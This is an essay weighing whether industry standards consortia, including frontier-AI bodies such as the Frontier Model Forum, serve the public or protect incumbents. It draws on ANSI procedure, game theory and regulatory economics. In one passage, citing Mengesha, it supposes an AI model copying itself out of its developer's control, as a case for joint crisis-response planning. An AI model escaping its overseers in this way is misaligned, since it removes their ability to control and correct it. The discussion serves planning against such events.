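# Industry consortia that write technical standards: public benefit or incumbent protection

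## What industry standards bodies do and how a standard becomes compulsory

An industry standards body is an organisation in which companies, engineers and other interested parties write technical standards together. A standard is a written specification, test method or practice for repeated common use. It can define the thread of a screw, how a laboratory tests a boiler, or what a term in a supply contract means. Standards from private bodies nearly always start out voluntary, but some become compulsory because a legislature, a regulator or a powerful customer insists on them.

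The companies that write standards together usually compete with each other, and many also lobby governments on the same subjects. People have long disagreed about whether their joint bodies mainly serve the public or mainly protect the members, and that dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023 as an industry-funded non-profit to work on the safety of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A second body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), may follow. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on such a body with other large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's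 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, but no news of a launch had appeared by 6 December 2026.

### Who joins, who pays and who votes

No single national body writes standards for the United States. Breitenberg (2009), in *The ABC's of Standards Activities*, an introduction written for the federal measurement institute NIST, put the total at roughly 50,000 voluntary standards from more than 600 private organisations, about 19 of which produced the vast majority. Industry is the system's main supporter, according to StandardsPortal, an information site on American standards. The organisations set different terms for participation.

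| Body | Who joins | Who pays | Who votes on a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional society, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) | Individual members of a profession | Members, and often the employers who send them to meetings | Committee members, in their own names |
| Trade association, such as the Aerospace Industries Association | Firms in one industry | Member firms | Member firms, and in some associations outsiders too |
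| Standards consortium, such as the FMF | Firms that qualify and pay | Member firms | Member firms, sometimes only some of them |
| Accredited standards developer, such as ASTM International | Anyone with a direct and material interest | Varies, but fees must not keep interested parties out | A committee with a balance of interests |
| Self-regulatory organisation, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Firms in the industry, in FINRA's case because the law requires it | Member firms | A board, in FINRA's case under a government regulator |

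These categories overlap. Societies and associations can both earn accreditation, and according to the US Department of Defense, many, if not most, of the trade associations that wrote standards had it in 2005. Engineers who vote in their own names are not necessarily independent, either. The Department of Defense warned its staff that people whose employers pay for them to attend will probably reflect their employers' interests, whatever the society's official position.

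Consortia and trade associations tend to be the most closed. The Department of Defense's 2005 guide, *Non-Government Standards Bodies*, explained that they may exclude certain kinds of representative and deny some participants a vote. ASTM International is near the other extreme, with open membership, low fees and strict rules on balance. Open membership can slow the work down, however, because people with no real stake in the outcome can join. According to the guide, nobody had shown that one form was better than another. But the Department is a large buyer of standardised goods, and a would-be competitor excluded by a membership rule might disagree.

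### One standard, from proposal to revision

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits and audits standards developers and approves their documents as American National Standards. Its *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025) sets out the procedure, which a standard for water pipe can illustrate.

Most drafting involves a choice between a performance standard and a design standard, which Breitenberg illustrates with pipe. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test for it, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge. The design standard is easier for an inspector to check, but it excludes makers of plastic pipe, however strong their plastic is.

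The developer begins by publishing a notice of the project, and outsiders have 30 days to comment. If someone objects that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing American National Standard, the developer must try to bring the affected parties together within 90 days, before the draft goes out for public review. Their discussion is binding only if they agree that it should be.

The draft goes to a committee that ANSI calls the "consensus body". The developer may not reserve votes for members of any organisation. It sorts the committee's members into interest categories and must at least consider including producers, users and a general-interest group. For a pipe standard, it might add insurers, labour unions or testing laboratories. On safety standards, no category customarily holds more than a third of the seats; on other standards, each category need only fall short of a majority.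 A developer whose committee lacks balance must seek more members, but ANSI can approve a different formula, and it requires a test for dominance by a single interest only if an interested party complains in writing.

ANSI does not allow the committee to write a standard that requires a branded product or a particular testing laboratory. If complying with the standard would require using a patent, the holder must promise to license it, either free or on reasonable terms without unfair discrimination.

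The committee then votes on the draft. ANSI gives an example of an acceptable rule: a majority of the committee must cast a ballot, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting must approve, not counting abstentions. Suppose the pipe committee has 30 members, ten of them producers. If everyone votes yes or no, approval takes 20 votes, so the producers need ten allies to pass a draft. They cannot block one alone, because the other 20 members make exactly two-thirds. But if only 16 members cast ballots and three of them abstain, nine votes are enough, and the ten producers can pass the draft by themselves. ANSI requires that every member have the chance to vote, including those who miss a meeting, but the cap on seats protects users only if they vote.

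The committee must try to resolve every relevant objection, whether it came with a negative vote or from the public. Each objector receives a written answer with reasons. Unresolved objections go back to the whole committee, whose members may then change their votes. Any substantive change to the text goes out for public comment again. Consensus here means general agreement, so a standard can pass despite determined opposition.

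A party that claims it was harmed by something the developer did or failed to do can appeal, first to the developer and then to ANSI. The appellant carries the burden of proof. Developers must hear appeals about procedure, such as a complaint that the committee never properly considered a technical point, but can choose whether to hear other appeals. The plastic-pipe maker can therefore win by showing that nobody answered its test data, but will usually fail if it argues that the committee misread the data.

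If objections to a proposed American National Standard remain, a review board at ANSI examines the record before publication. The board can refuse a standard that is unfair or contrary to the public interest. In practice, ANSI approves how a committee developed the standard and not its content, according to *Z136 Consensus Process*, a guide from LIA, which runs the American committee on laser safety. The developer must revise or reaffirm an approved standard within five years or obtain an extension. ANSI withdraws a standard that has been neither revised nor reaffirmed after ten years.

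Standards developers accept these procedures partly for legal reasons. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces the rules on openness, balance and appeals to antitrust law, trade law, government purchasing rules and institutional custom. Antitrust law exerts the strongest pressure, because competitors who meet to agree on what they will sell can resemble a cartel. A US act of 2004 protects standards development organisations from "per se" liability, under which a court condemns an agreement without weighing its effects. The protection covers only bodies whose procedures incorporate openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Contreras (2019) describes a case in which AMTSO, an industry group for the testing of anti-malware software, claimed this protection after the testing company NSS sued it. In June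 2019 the US Department of Justice argued that the court should not dismiss the claims yet, because whether AMTSO qualified was a question of fact.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Even a standard that has been through the full procedure obliges nobody to follow it. Force comes from outside the document, by one of these routes:

- Purchase contracts: a buyer writes the standard into the order, and a supplier who wants the order complies.
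- Certification: a laboratory such as Underwriters Laboratories tests products against a standard and lists those that pass, and buyers come to expect the mark.
- Insurance: an insurer makes compliance a condition of cover, or charges more without it.
- Liability in court: after an accident, a judge or jury may take an industry standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.
- Incorporation by reference: legislators or regulators make a standard compulsory by naming it in a law or regulation, as 49 US states had done by 2009 with all or part of ASME's boiler code.
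- Delegated statutory power: a legislature lets a private body make and enforce rules under public supervision, as FINRA does for brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Breitenberg calls a standard "quasi-mandatory" when the pressure to follow it comes from the market. Her example is health care, where informed buyers insist on the relevant standards and manufacturers fear lawsuits, so a firm that wants to compete has little choice but to comply. For self-regulation, a rule is binding when a firm that breaks it cannot choose to avoid the consequence. That consequence may be a legal penalty, the loss of insurance or market access, or expulsion, but only if the expelled firm loses business as a result.

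Whether federal agencies use a standard depends partly on how it was written. *Circular No. A-119*, issued by the White House budget office (OMB), directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in purchasing and regulation instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own anyway must report its reasons. A voluntary consensus standard must come from a body with openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus, much the same attributes as in the 2004 act. A closed consortium's standard does not qualify for the preference, but agencies may still use it where no consensus standard suits the purpose. When agencies choose any standard, OMB asks them to consider whether fees or membership rules kept small firms and public interest groups out of the drafting.

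### Lobbying and section 501(c)(6)

People who argue about whether a standards body lobbies often define lobbying differently. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, gave Fortune (2023) a very broad definition, under which any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses narrower categories. Its *Notice 1333* lists the political spending that a business cannot deduct from its taxes: election campaigns, attempts to influence legislation, attempts to sway the public on legislative matters, and direct contact with certain executive officials to influence their official acts. All of these except election spending are lobbying in the ordinary sense. An engineer who explains a test method to a junior civil servant is lobbying under Fagan's definition but probably not under the IRS's.

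Many American trade associations, and some consortia, are exempt from income tax as "business leagues" under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code. The FMF is one of them. The IRS states that a business league may lobby without endangering its exemption, so long as the lobbying is germane to its exempt purpose. The league may have to tell members how much of their dues goes to lobbying, or pay a tax on the amount. Lobbying can even be its primary activity, according to an IRS training text, and the IRS once granted the exemption to an organisation that only advocated legislation. The Congressional Research Service (2024) refers to "an unlimited amount of lobbying". Some secondary accounts wrongly state that business leagues may not lobby, possibly because they confuse them with charities under section 501(c)(3), which face much tighter limits.

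The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says on its *Our mission* page that it "does not engage in lobbying". The FMF chose this policy and could drop it without losing its tax status, and its member companies remain free to lobby themselves. The tax status doesn't show that the FMF benefits the public, because a business league qualifies by working to improve business conditions in a whole line of business, which may or may not be good for everyone else.

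### Protection from rivals and protection from law

Critics who accuse a standards body of protecting incumbents, the firms already established in a market, may have either of two complaints in mind. Protection from rivals means that a standard makes it harder for other firms to compete. Copper producers who get copper written into the pipe standard have it, and so does any firm that gains from a rule which burdens its competitors more than itself, a tactic that economists call raising rivals' costs. Protection from law means that the industry escapes, weakens or delays regulation. If pipe makers publish a voluntary code on lead in drinking water and legislators then drop a bill on the subject, the makers have forestalled a law. (Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is a different thing, although companies may lobby for it with the same aim.)

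Evidence that firms are protected from legislation is not evidence that incumbents are protected from rivals, or vice versa. The code on lead spares every pipe maker from the bill, including newcomers, and may do nothing to keep rivals out. If a strict licensing statute would cost a large firm little and a start-up a great deal, the large firm may support the statute, giving up its protection from law to gain protection from rivals.

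## The view that shared standards serve the public

People who defend industry standards bodies argue that competitors can do some useful things only by acting together. Between 1919 and 1921, American manufacturers made beds and mattresses in 78 sizes. One company was making full-width bed springs in 206 styles. Many manufacturers would have saved money by making a few sizes in long runs, but according to *Standard Sizes*, a background paper for the World Bank by the historian Dunlavy, a firm that cut its range alone risked losing customers to a rival that still offered everything. Each firm could set its own standards, but a bed maker complained in 1922 that these were "perfectly useless so far as other bed manufacturers were concerned".

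### Why firms need to move together

Game theorists call this kind of situation a coordination game. In the table below, two bed makers, A and B, each choose between a common set of sizes and their own full range. The numbers are invented profits, with A's first.

| | B adopts the common sizes | B keeps its own sizes |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the common sizes | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A keeps its own sizes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

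If firm B keeps its own sizes, firm A earns 2 by keeping its own and only 1 by switching to the shared standard, so A doesn't switch. B faces the same choice, so both stay at 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would each earn if both switched. But if each firm is confident that the other will switch, each does best by switching too. Afterwards neither has a reason to go back, so nobody has to fine or inspect them. A standards committee can give them the credible way to switch at the same time that they need.

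The bed makers agreed on four standard sizes in 1922, and within a decade 90 per cent of the industry's output conformed. By 1930 American industries had standard sizes for more than 100 commodities, from milk bottles to shovels. However, Dunlavy's history is weaker evidence for purely private bodies than these figures alone would be. Some trades had tried to reduce variety by themselves before the First World War, with little success. Wartime officials then pushed manufacturers into agreements, and when the controls ended and a slump followed, many firms went back to their old ranges. A slump can raise the 3 in the table above the 4, because a firm desperate for customers gains more by offering an extra size. The lasting agreements came after Herbert Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, offered his department's help in organising and publicising them.

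Safety precautions are harder to share than bed sizes, because a firm that skips them can take business from firms that don't. Here A and B each decide whether to pay for a precaution:

| | B pays | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A earns 1 more by skipping than by paying, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both skip and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 1 for skipping solves it, whereas a promise to pay does not, because each firm gains by breaking the promise. With a penalty of 1.5, A earns 2.5 by skipping while B pays, which is less than the 3 it earns by paying. If B skips, A earns 0.5 by skipping too and 1 by paying. The penalty might be a fine or the loss of a certificate that customers demand. A company that wants to be careful may therefore sincerely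 ask for a rule that binds it and everyone else.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies similar reasoning to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer that slows its work, restricts how people may use a model or keeps emergency capacity in reserve bears the cost alone, while everyone benefits. Anthropic has noted that it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped investing in prevention when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. Mengesha doesn't measure how much developers underinvest, but the incentive described is plausible.

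### What engineers know, and what one firm's failure costs the rest

Engineers and sales staff inside an industry often know things that a regulator would learn only later. In the early twentieth century, the Timken-Detroit Axle Company kept receiving complaints because some of the many small car makers it supplied had fitted axles too small for their cars. Hochfelder and Helper (1996), in *Suppliers and Product Development in the Early American Automobile Industry*, recount how Timken's sales manager, Eugene Lewis, doubted the weight that the designers of the Auburn car had given him. The finished car weighed 4,400 pounds, far more than they had claimed. By 1917 Timken required a car's weight and engine output before it would supply axles. An official writing a rule on axles would have had to learn all this from Timken or from accidents.

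Defenders add that a committee can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. The Frontier Model Forum calls its report on frontier capability assessments a "snapshot" because the science is advancing rapidly. These assessments test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. A statute that specified the tests in detail might be out of date before legislators returned to it. But the speed advantage depends on the procedure. A committee that follows ANSI's rules on public comment, objections and appeals may take a long time, and a closed consortium is quicker partly because fewer people can object.

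Inside knowledge also gives firms bargaining power. As Mengesha points out, companies may prefer to stay vague about what would make them act because this helps them negotiate with regulators and competitors. The information argument is therefore a good reason to include engineers on the committee, but a weaker one for excluding everyone except their employers.

Firms may have a selfish reason to share what they know, because one firm's failure can damage all of them. When an axle broke, customers blamed both the car maker and the axle maker. Benjamin Briscoe, an early car manufacturer, complained that "piratical" producers, who sold a few bad cars and a lot of watered stock, had discredited the whole industry with bankers and investors. American nuclear operators began inspecting one another for similar reasons after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

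Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, modelled sellers of goods whose quality buyers can judge only after using them. Such sellers may benefit from setting and enforcing a standard themselves, and their incentive is stronger when the group is small and monitoring is cheap. Frontier AI has few developers, which should strengthen the incentive. But checking what a rival does inside its laboratory may be expensive, so the model's prediction for these developers isn't obvious.

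### When buyers cannot judge quality

A minimum standard can also help buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose half the makers of a product sell good units, which cost 8 to make and are worth 10 to a buyer. The other half sell poor units, which cost 3 to make and are worth 4. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 7. The makers of good units lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Only poor units remain, and buyers will then pay at most 4.

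If a minimum standard admits only good units, their makers return to the market. Each sale of a good unit creates 2 in value (10 minus 8), whereas each sale of a poor one created 1 (4 minus 3). But this gain depends on the costs. If a poor unit cost only 1 to make, each sale would create 3, and excluding poor units would do more harm than good.

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that this decline in quality occurs generally in markets where sellers know more than buyers. In Leland's model, minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, though they are not generally the best possible solution. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, retested the model and agreed that the problem is general and that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. But under a different assumption about suppliers' opportunity costs (what they give up by supplying this market),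 Metzger no longer found that quality would generally be too low. Buyers' ignorance is therefore not enough to justify a standard.

Leland's argument fits products that disappoint or injure their buyers, but it fits less well when the victim is a stranger. A customer may be happy with an AI model that somebody else uses to attack a hospital's computers, and would not necessarily pay more for a model that refused such requests. The prisoner's dilemma described above, in which a careful firm loses business by taking precautions, fits this kind of harm better.

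### The car industry's standards programme

The defenders' best historical example is probably the Society of Automobile Engineers (SAE), now SAE International. Engineers founded it in 1905 and joined as individuals. From about 1910 it took over the technical work of a trade association that was breaking up, and began to write standards for car parts and materials. It reportedly cut the number of seamless steel tube sizes from 1,600 to 221, and the number of lock washer types from 300 to about 30. Commercial Motor, a trade paper, reported in 1915 that the society had also reduced the number of special steels, partly by merging nearly identical specifications.

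By 1921 the SAE had 224 standards, and a trade journal estimated that they saved $750 million, or 15 per cent of the retail value of all cars sold. Nobody could observe what the cars would have cost without the standards, so the estimate is better evidence of the industry's enthusiasm than of the amount saved. Still, suppliers had a clear reason to prefer making 221 sizes of tube instead of 1,600.

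Thompson (1954), in *Intercompany Technical Standardization in the Early American Automobile Industry*, complained that historians had generally overlooked these agreements, and set out to trace how changing business conditions influenced them. One such condition was that small car makers depended on outside suppliers for parts. More than a hundred car makers entered the market between about 1903 and 1918, and Hochfelder and Helper describe how nearly all of them assembled their cars from engines, transmissions and chassis made by other firms. This took little capital or technical expertise. If parts came in common sizes, assemblers could change suppliers more easily, and suppliers could sell the same part to many assemblers.

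Ford had less need of such agreements. According to *Explaining Vertical Integration* (Langlois and Robertson, 1989), Ford's engineers had to design many of their own machine tools for mass production. The company also bought a supplier of pressed steel in 1911 and moved the supplier's machinery to its own plant the following year. A firm that makes its own parts in huge numbers can standardise them without consulting other firms. The smaller makers therefore had the most to gain from the SAE's programme, which counts against the view that shared standards always favour the largest firms.

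However, the standards did not keep the small makers in business. In 1910, 35 car makers bought Timken axles, all of them small producers or makers of luxury cars, and 21 of them had left the industry by 1916. By 1920, Ford and General Motors made three-quarters of the cars sold in the United States. Hochfelder and Helper argue that entry became harder partly because the large firms chose to make more of their own components. Independent suppliers of key components then lost the volume they needed to produce cheaply, and small car makers lost the suppliers' design expertise, losses that common sizes for tubes and washers could not offset.

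### Industrial self-government

Paul Gough Agnew turned the engineers' practical case into a political one. From 1919 to 1948 Agnew was secretary of the American Engineering Standards Committee, a private body that coordinated the standards work of companies, technical societies and trade associations (Russell, *P. G. Agnew and the Consensus Principle for American Industrial Standards*). In a 1926 essay titled "A Step Toward Industrial Self-Government", Agnew observed that the people of Oshkosh, not Congress, decide whether their city should build a bridge, because they will use it and pay for it. Agnew concluded that "the very limited groups directly interested" in an industrial problem should likewise solve it themselves, through cooperation (quoted in Russell 2014, *Ideological Origins of Open Standards II*).

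Agnew's comparison holds only if the group includes the people who will walk over the bridge. A committee of boiler makers that decides how strong a boiler must be looks more like a group of contractors voting on how much steel to use. Agnew's organisation had tried to address this problem by 1928, when it renamed itself the American Standards Association and defined its "consensus principle", which held that all parties with an interest in a proposed standard should have a voice in writing it. Historians disagree about the result. Mihm, in *Private Standards, Public Power*, describes Agnew's career as part of a "corporate capture" of standard setting, in which federal agencies had earlier played a significant role. JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy are more sympathetic in *Engineering Rules* (2019), which presents the history of standard setting since 1880 as a social movement of engineers who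 believed that technical committees working by consensus could serve the public where governments and markets fell short.

The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar case for frontier AI. It says it draws on its member companies' technical and operational expertise to keep the most advanced systems safe and secure. Its three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards development, to advance science and independent research, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It also wants a shared understanding of threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about), evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. These aims combine the information and coordination arguments, but stating them doesn't show that the public benefits. The Forum also falls short of Agnew's consensus principle because companies run it, although it offers to work with outsiders.

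Mengesha suggests that such a forum could help companies and governments plan how to respond together if efforts to prevent harm fail. Developers' safety frameworks, which state which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, focus on prevention and give little guidance on a joint response. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control but then failed to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was, the developer, its rivals, cloud providers and government agencies might have to discuss what each intended to do for the first time during the crisis. Nuclear regulators at least have a common scale for classifying incidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during an emergency.

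Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses to scenarios written by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file dated plans in a standard form, listing what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Reviewers could look for gaps and conflicts. Organisations might also post bonds, to be forfeited if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. A minimal version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, and a consortium of AI laboratories could be one place to start. But the full proposal would put the registry under a public authority, so it supports coordination more clearly than industry control.

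### A standard can be shared and weak

One objection is that competitors can agree on a standard that requires very little of them. In the safety game above, suppose a weak standard costs almost nothing, prevents a few accidents and leaves each firm with 2.2. Both firms prefer that to the 2 they earn without any standard, and they may sign it far more readily than a strict one with penalties. The table also leaves out everyone other than A and B, including the people an accident would hurt. This hardly matters for lock washers, because nearly any sensible set of sizes will do as long as everyone uses it, but how strict a safety standard is matters at least as much as whether firms agree on it.

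Defenders can answer that a weak standard is often better than none, because members remain free to exceed it and the committee can raise it later. Mengesha argues that an imperfect arrangement adopted soon is better than a perfect one adopted late, because institutions need practice. Countries' ability to carry out the International Health Regulations, for example, has lagged behind their formal commitments, which Mengesha takes as a reason to start early. Leland even expected industries that write their own quality standards to set them too high, although a high standard can harm competitors who can't meet it.

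This answer is convincing only if there would otherwise have been no standard. A weak standard can do harm if it leads customers to relax or legislators to drop a stronger rule. Mengesha concedes that companies might file plans they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out, that filed plans might create false confidence, and that regulated firms might try to narrow the range of threats under discussion. A better test of a shared safety standard is whether it makes at least one member do something burdensome that it was not already doing, and whether a member that refuses suffers for it. The SAE's washer standard needed to meet only the first half of that test, because a car maker that insisted on odd washers mostly hurt itself.

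## The view that shared standards protect established firms

A standard can be unfair because most of the burden of following it may fall on firms that had no part in writing it. People have long suspected established producers of arranging this on purpose. In the thirteenth century, London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match London's dimensions, which Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), describes as relief from competition. Buyers probably gained too, since they could be sure how wide a cloth would be. But weavers who used other widths had to adapt, while the Londoners could carry on as before.

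### Few producers, many customers

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups of large firms tend to organise and large, scattered groups tend not to. In a hypothetical case, a favourable standard would bring each of three firms $10 million a year and cost each of ten million customers $4. Getting it adopted takes $5 million of staff time. Any one of the firms would profit even if it paid the whole sum itself. The customers would lose $40 million between them, more than the firms' combined gain of $30 million, but nobody will spend a week reading drafts to save $4. Each customer would also benefit if someone else did it, so each has a reason to wait.

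Larger industries find it harder to organise, because each firm's share of the gain is smaller. Olson proposed that they manage it through associations that sell members a useful service and also lobby. Technical standards could be such a service. However, Stigler (1971) noted in *The theory of economic regulation* that nobody had tested Olson's explanation.

According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the Chicago economist George Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers would defeat unorganised consumers in politics. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost consumers $5 billion a year, or about $25 per American. The oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion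 in cash, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms.

Stigler's best example for a study of standards is truck regulation. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds if a truck served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, even though the damage to the road was the same. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel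 trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Better roads can bear heavier trucks, so we would also expect legislators who were protecting the public to set looser limits where the roads were better.

Stigler "overclaims", according to an essay in ProMarket, and some of his own evidence shows regulation favouring small firms. Under the oil quotas, small refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, against 3.8 per cent for the largest. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in a market. Public procedures also cause costly delays and let powerful outsiders into the industry's discussions. A closed consortium has fewer of these checks, so by Stigler's reasoning it might protect large firms better than a public agency would, provided that it could enforce its rules.

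### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, Bruce Yandle joined a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. Many of them already knew quite a bit. More surprisingly, people from the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules, and some were afraid he would get rid of those rules.

Yandle, who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained regulation by comparing it to the laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because people who want a drink on Sunday have to buy it from a bootlegger. The Baptists give a public reason for the laws that the bootleggers could not credibly give. Officials are content because a closing law is easy to administer. Yandle thought officials generally prefer uniform rules because they leave fewer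 decisions to get wrong and have "a false ring of fairness".

The theory doesn't require anyone to lie. The Baptists are sincere, and drinking may do the harm they say it does. Likewise, proof that a company would profit from a safety rule doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), called his theory "perhaps novel but crude", and it explains why a coalition forms better than it predicts whether the coalition's rule will be good.

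### How a firm gains from its rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens and compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The large firm loses more money than its smaller rivals in the meantime, and may never recover it. Raising rivals' costs does not require this loss. Rivals with higher costs cut their output at once, so the large firm can raise its price or sell more even if nobody leaves the market. A compulsory product standard, they wrote, may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

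Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm gains if the standard raises the price it can charge, at its original output, by more than it raises its own average cost. That price increase is

rise in the fringe's marginal cost ÷ (1 + *d* / (*f* × *s*))

where *d* is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent), *f* is the fringe's share of the market and *s* is the elasticity of its supply. Suppose *d* is 0.4, *f* is 0.4 and *s* is 1. The denominator is then 2, so a standard that adds $1 to the fringe's marginal cost lets the dominant firm charge 50 cents more. It profits if the standard adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost.

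If customers can easily buy something else, *d* is large and the price hardly changes. A standard that bound only American AI start-ups might therefore do little for the large American developers if customers could switch to cheap Chinese models. A voluntary standard also has to be hard to ignore before it raises a rival's costs, and that depends on buyers, insurers, courts or legislators.

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, added that a rule can sometimes benefit every firm in an industry. If it makes the last units of output more expensive to produce, the market price may rise by more than the firms' average costs. The rule then raises profits at customers' expense, as an agreement to restrict output would.

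### A worked example: the cost of testing

Safety testing often costs about the same however many customers a product has. Suppose two developers sell similar AI subscriptions at $200 a year, and a standard requires each to spend $50 million a year on testing.

| | Large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions sold | 100 million | 500,000 |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Testing cost | $50 million | $50 million |
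| Testing cost as a share of revenue | 0.25% | 50% |
| Testing cost per subscription | $0.50 | $100 |

The same bill costs the start-up $99.50 more per subscription than it costs the large developer. If all other costs come to $180 per subscription for both firms, the large developer still makes $19.50 on each one and the start-up loses $80. The start-up would need 2.5 million subscriptions to break even, five times as many as it has. If it gives up, and the large developer can then raise its price by more than 50 cents without losing customers, the increase more than covers what the standard costs the large developer.

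This mechanism differs from the one in Salop and Scheffman's formula. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. A fixed testing bill does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it need not raise prices while the start-up stays in business. It works by driving firms out or discouraging them from entering. Salop and colleagues point out that a potential entrant considers its average cost when deciding whether to enter, and the fixed bill raises that cost a great deal.

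The testing bill in the example would matter much less to a start-up that wants to train a frontier model. Training one costs billions of dollars, according to Konwinski in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. If the cost were $2 billion, the testing bill would add 2.5 per cent to it. Firms that build smaller models or adapt other people's have the most to fear, but only if the standard covers them.

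### Too strict or too lenient

Leland expected professions to set their own minimum standards too high because practitioners benefit from the higher prices that result. A higher minimum improves quality but reduces supply, which raises the price. The higher price is a transfer from customers to practitioners rather than a gain to society as a whole, so practitioners may keep raising the minimum after the extra quality has stopped being worth the lost supply.

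Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 dentists each provide one treatment, which costs 5 to provide and sells for 10. A harder examination would exclude 20 of them. The other 80 would provide treatment worth 1 more to each patient, at the same cost, and could charge 13. They would gain 240 in total. Their patients would lose 160, because each would pay 3 more for an improvement worth 1, and the excluded dentists would lose 100. Society would be worse off by at least 20, not counting the benefit lost by patients who go untreated, but the 80 dentists would vote for the examination because they gain from it.

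It is less clear how often professions behave like this. Stigler expected larger and more urban occupations to have obtained state licensing earlier, because they would have more political power. He tested this on 11 occupations, including barbers and veterinarians, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

A body that wants to keep legislation away has the opposite incentive, to write a standard that looks serious enough to satisfy legislators but burdens its members as little as possible. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which favours self-regulation, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies adopt voluntary governance partly "to stave off federal or state intervention".

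A standard meant to exclude rivals is likely to be too strict or badly fitted to the danger it addresses, like a rule that pipes must be copper. One meant to avoid regulation is likely to be too lenient. Firms that want to exclude rivals also have reason to ask for a compulsory standard, while firms that want to avoid regulation would rather keep it voluntary. If critics treat every strict standard as proof of exclusion and every lenient one as proof of evasion, no evidence could count against their theory.

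One body could nevertheless do both, if its standard were expensive to meet but easy for the founders to pass. Suppose that no result on the $50 million of tests in the example could stop a company from releasing a model. A large developer that already ran such tests would change nothing, while the start-up would still have to find the money. Legislators would see an impressive file of test results. It would therefore help to know what the tests cost and how often the founders' models fail them. A low failure rate would not by itself show that the standard is too easy, because the founders may have made their models safer in order to pass.

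### Who makes the charge about AI

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the large American developers a "cartel" in the Cohere essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (13 September 2026). He accepts that AI has real risks and needs guardrails. He says the dispute is over who writes the rules, who may take part and whose interests the rules protect. He objects to a few dominant companies setting safety standards for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

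One of Gomez's precedents, the credit rating agencies, involves both exclusion and leniency. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, but it never published criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. By Gomez's account, there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. The case is a good warning about closed lists of approved evaluators, but it is a less exact parallel for a standards consortium because the agencies graded other companies' products, not their own.

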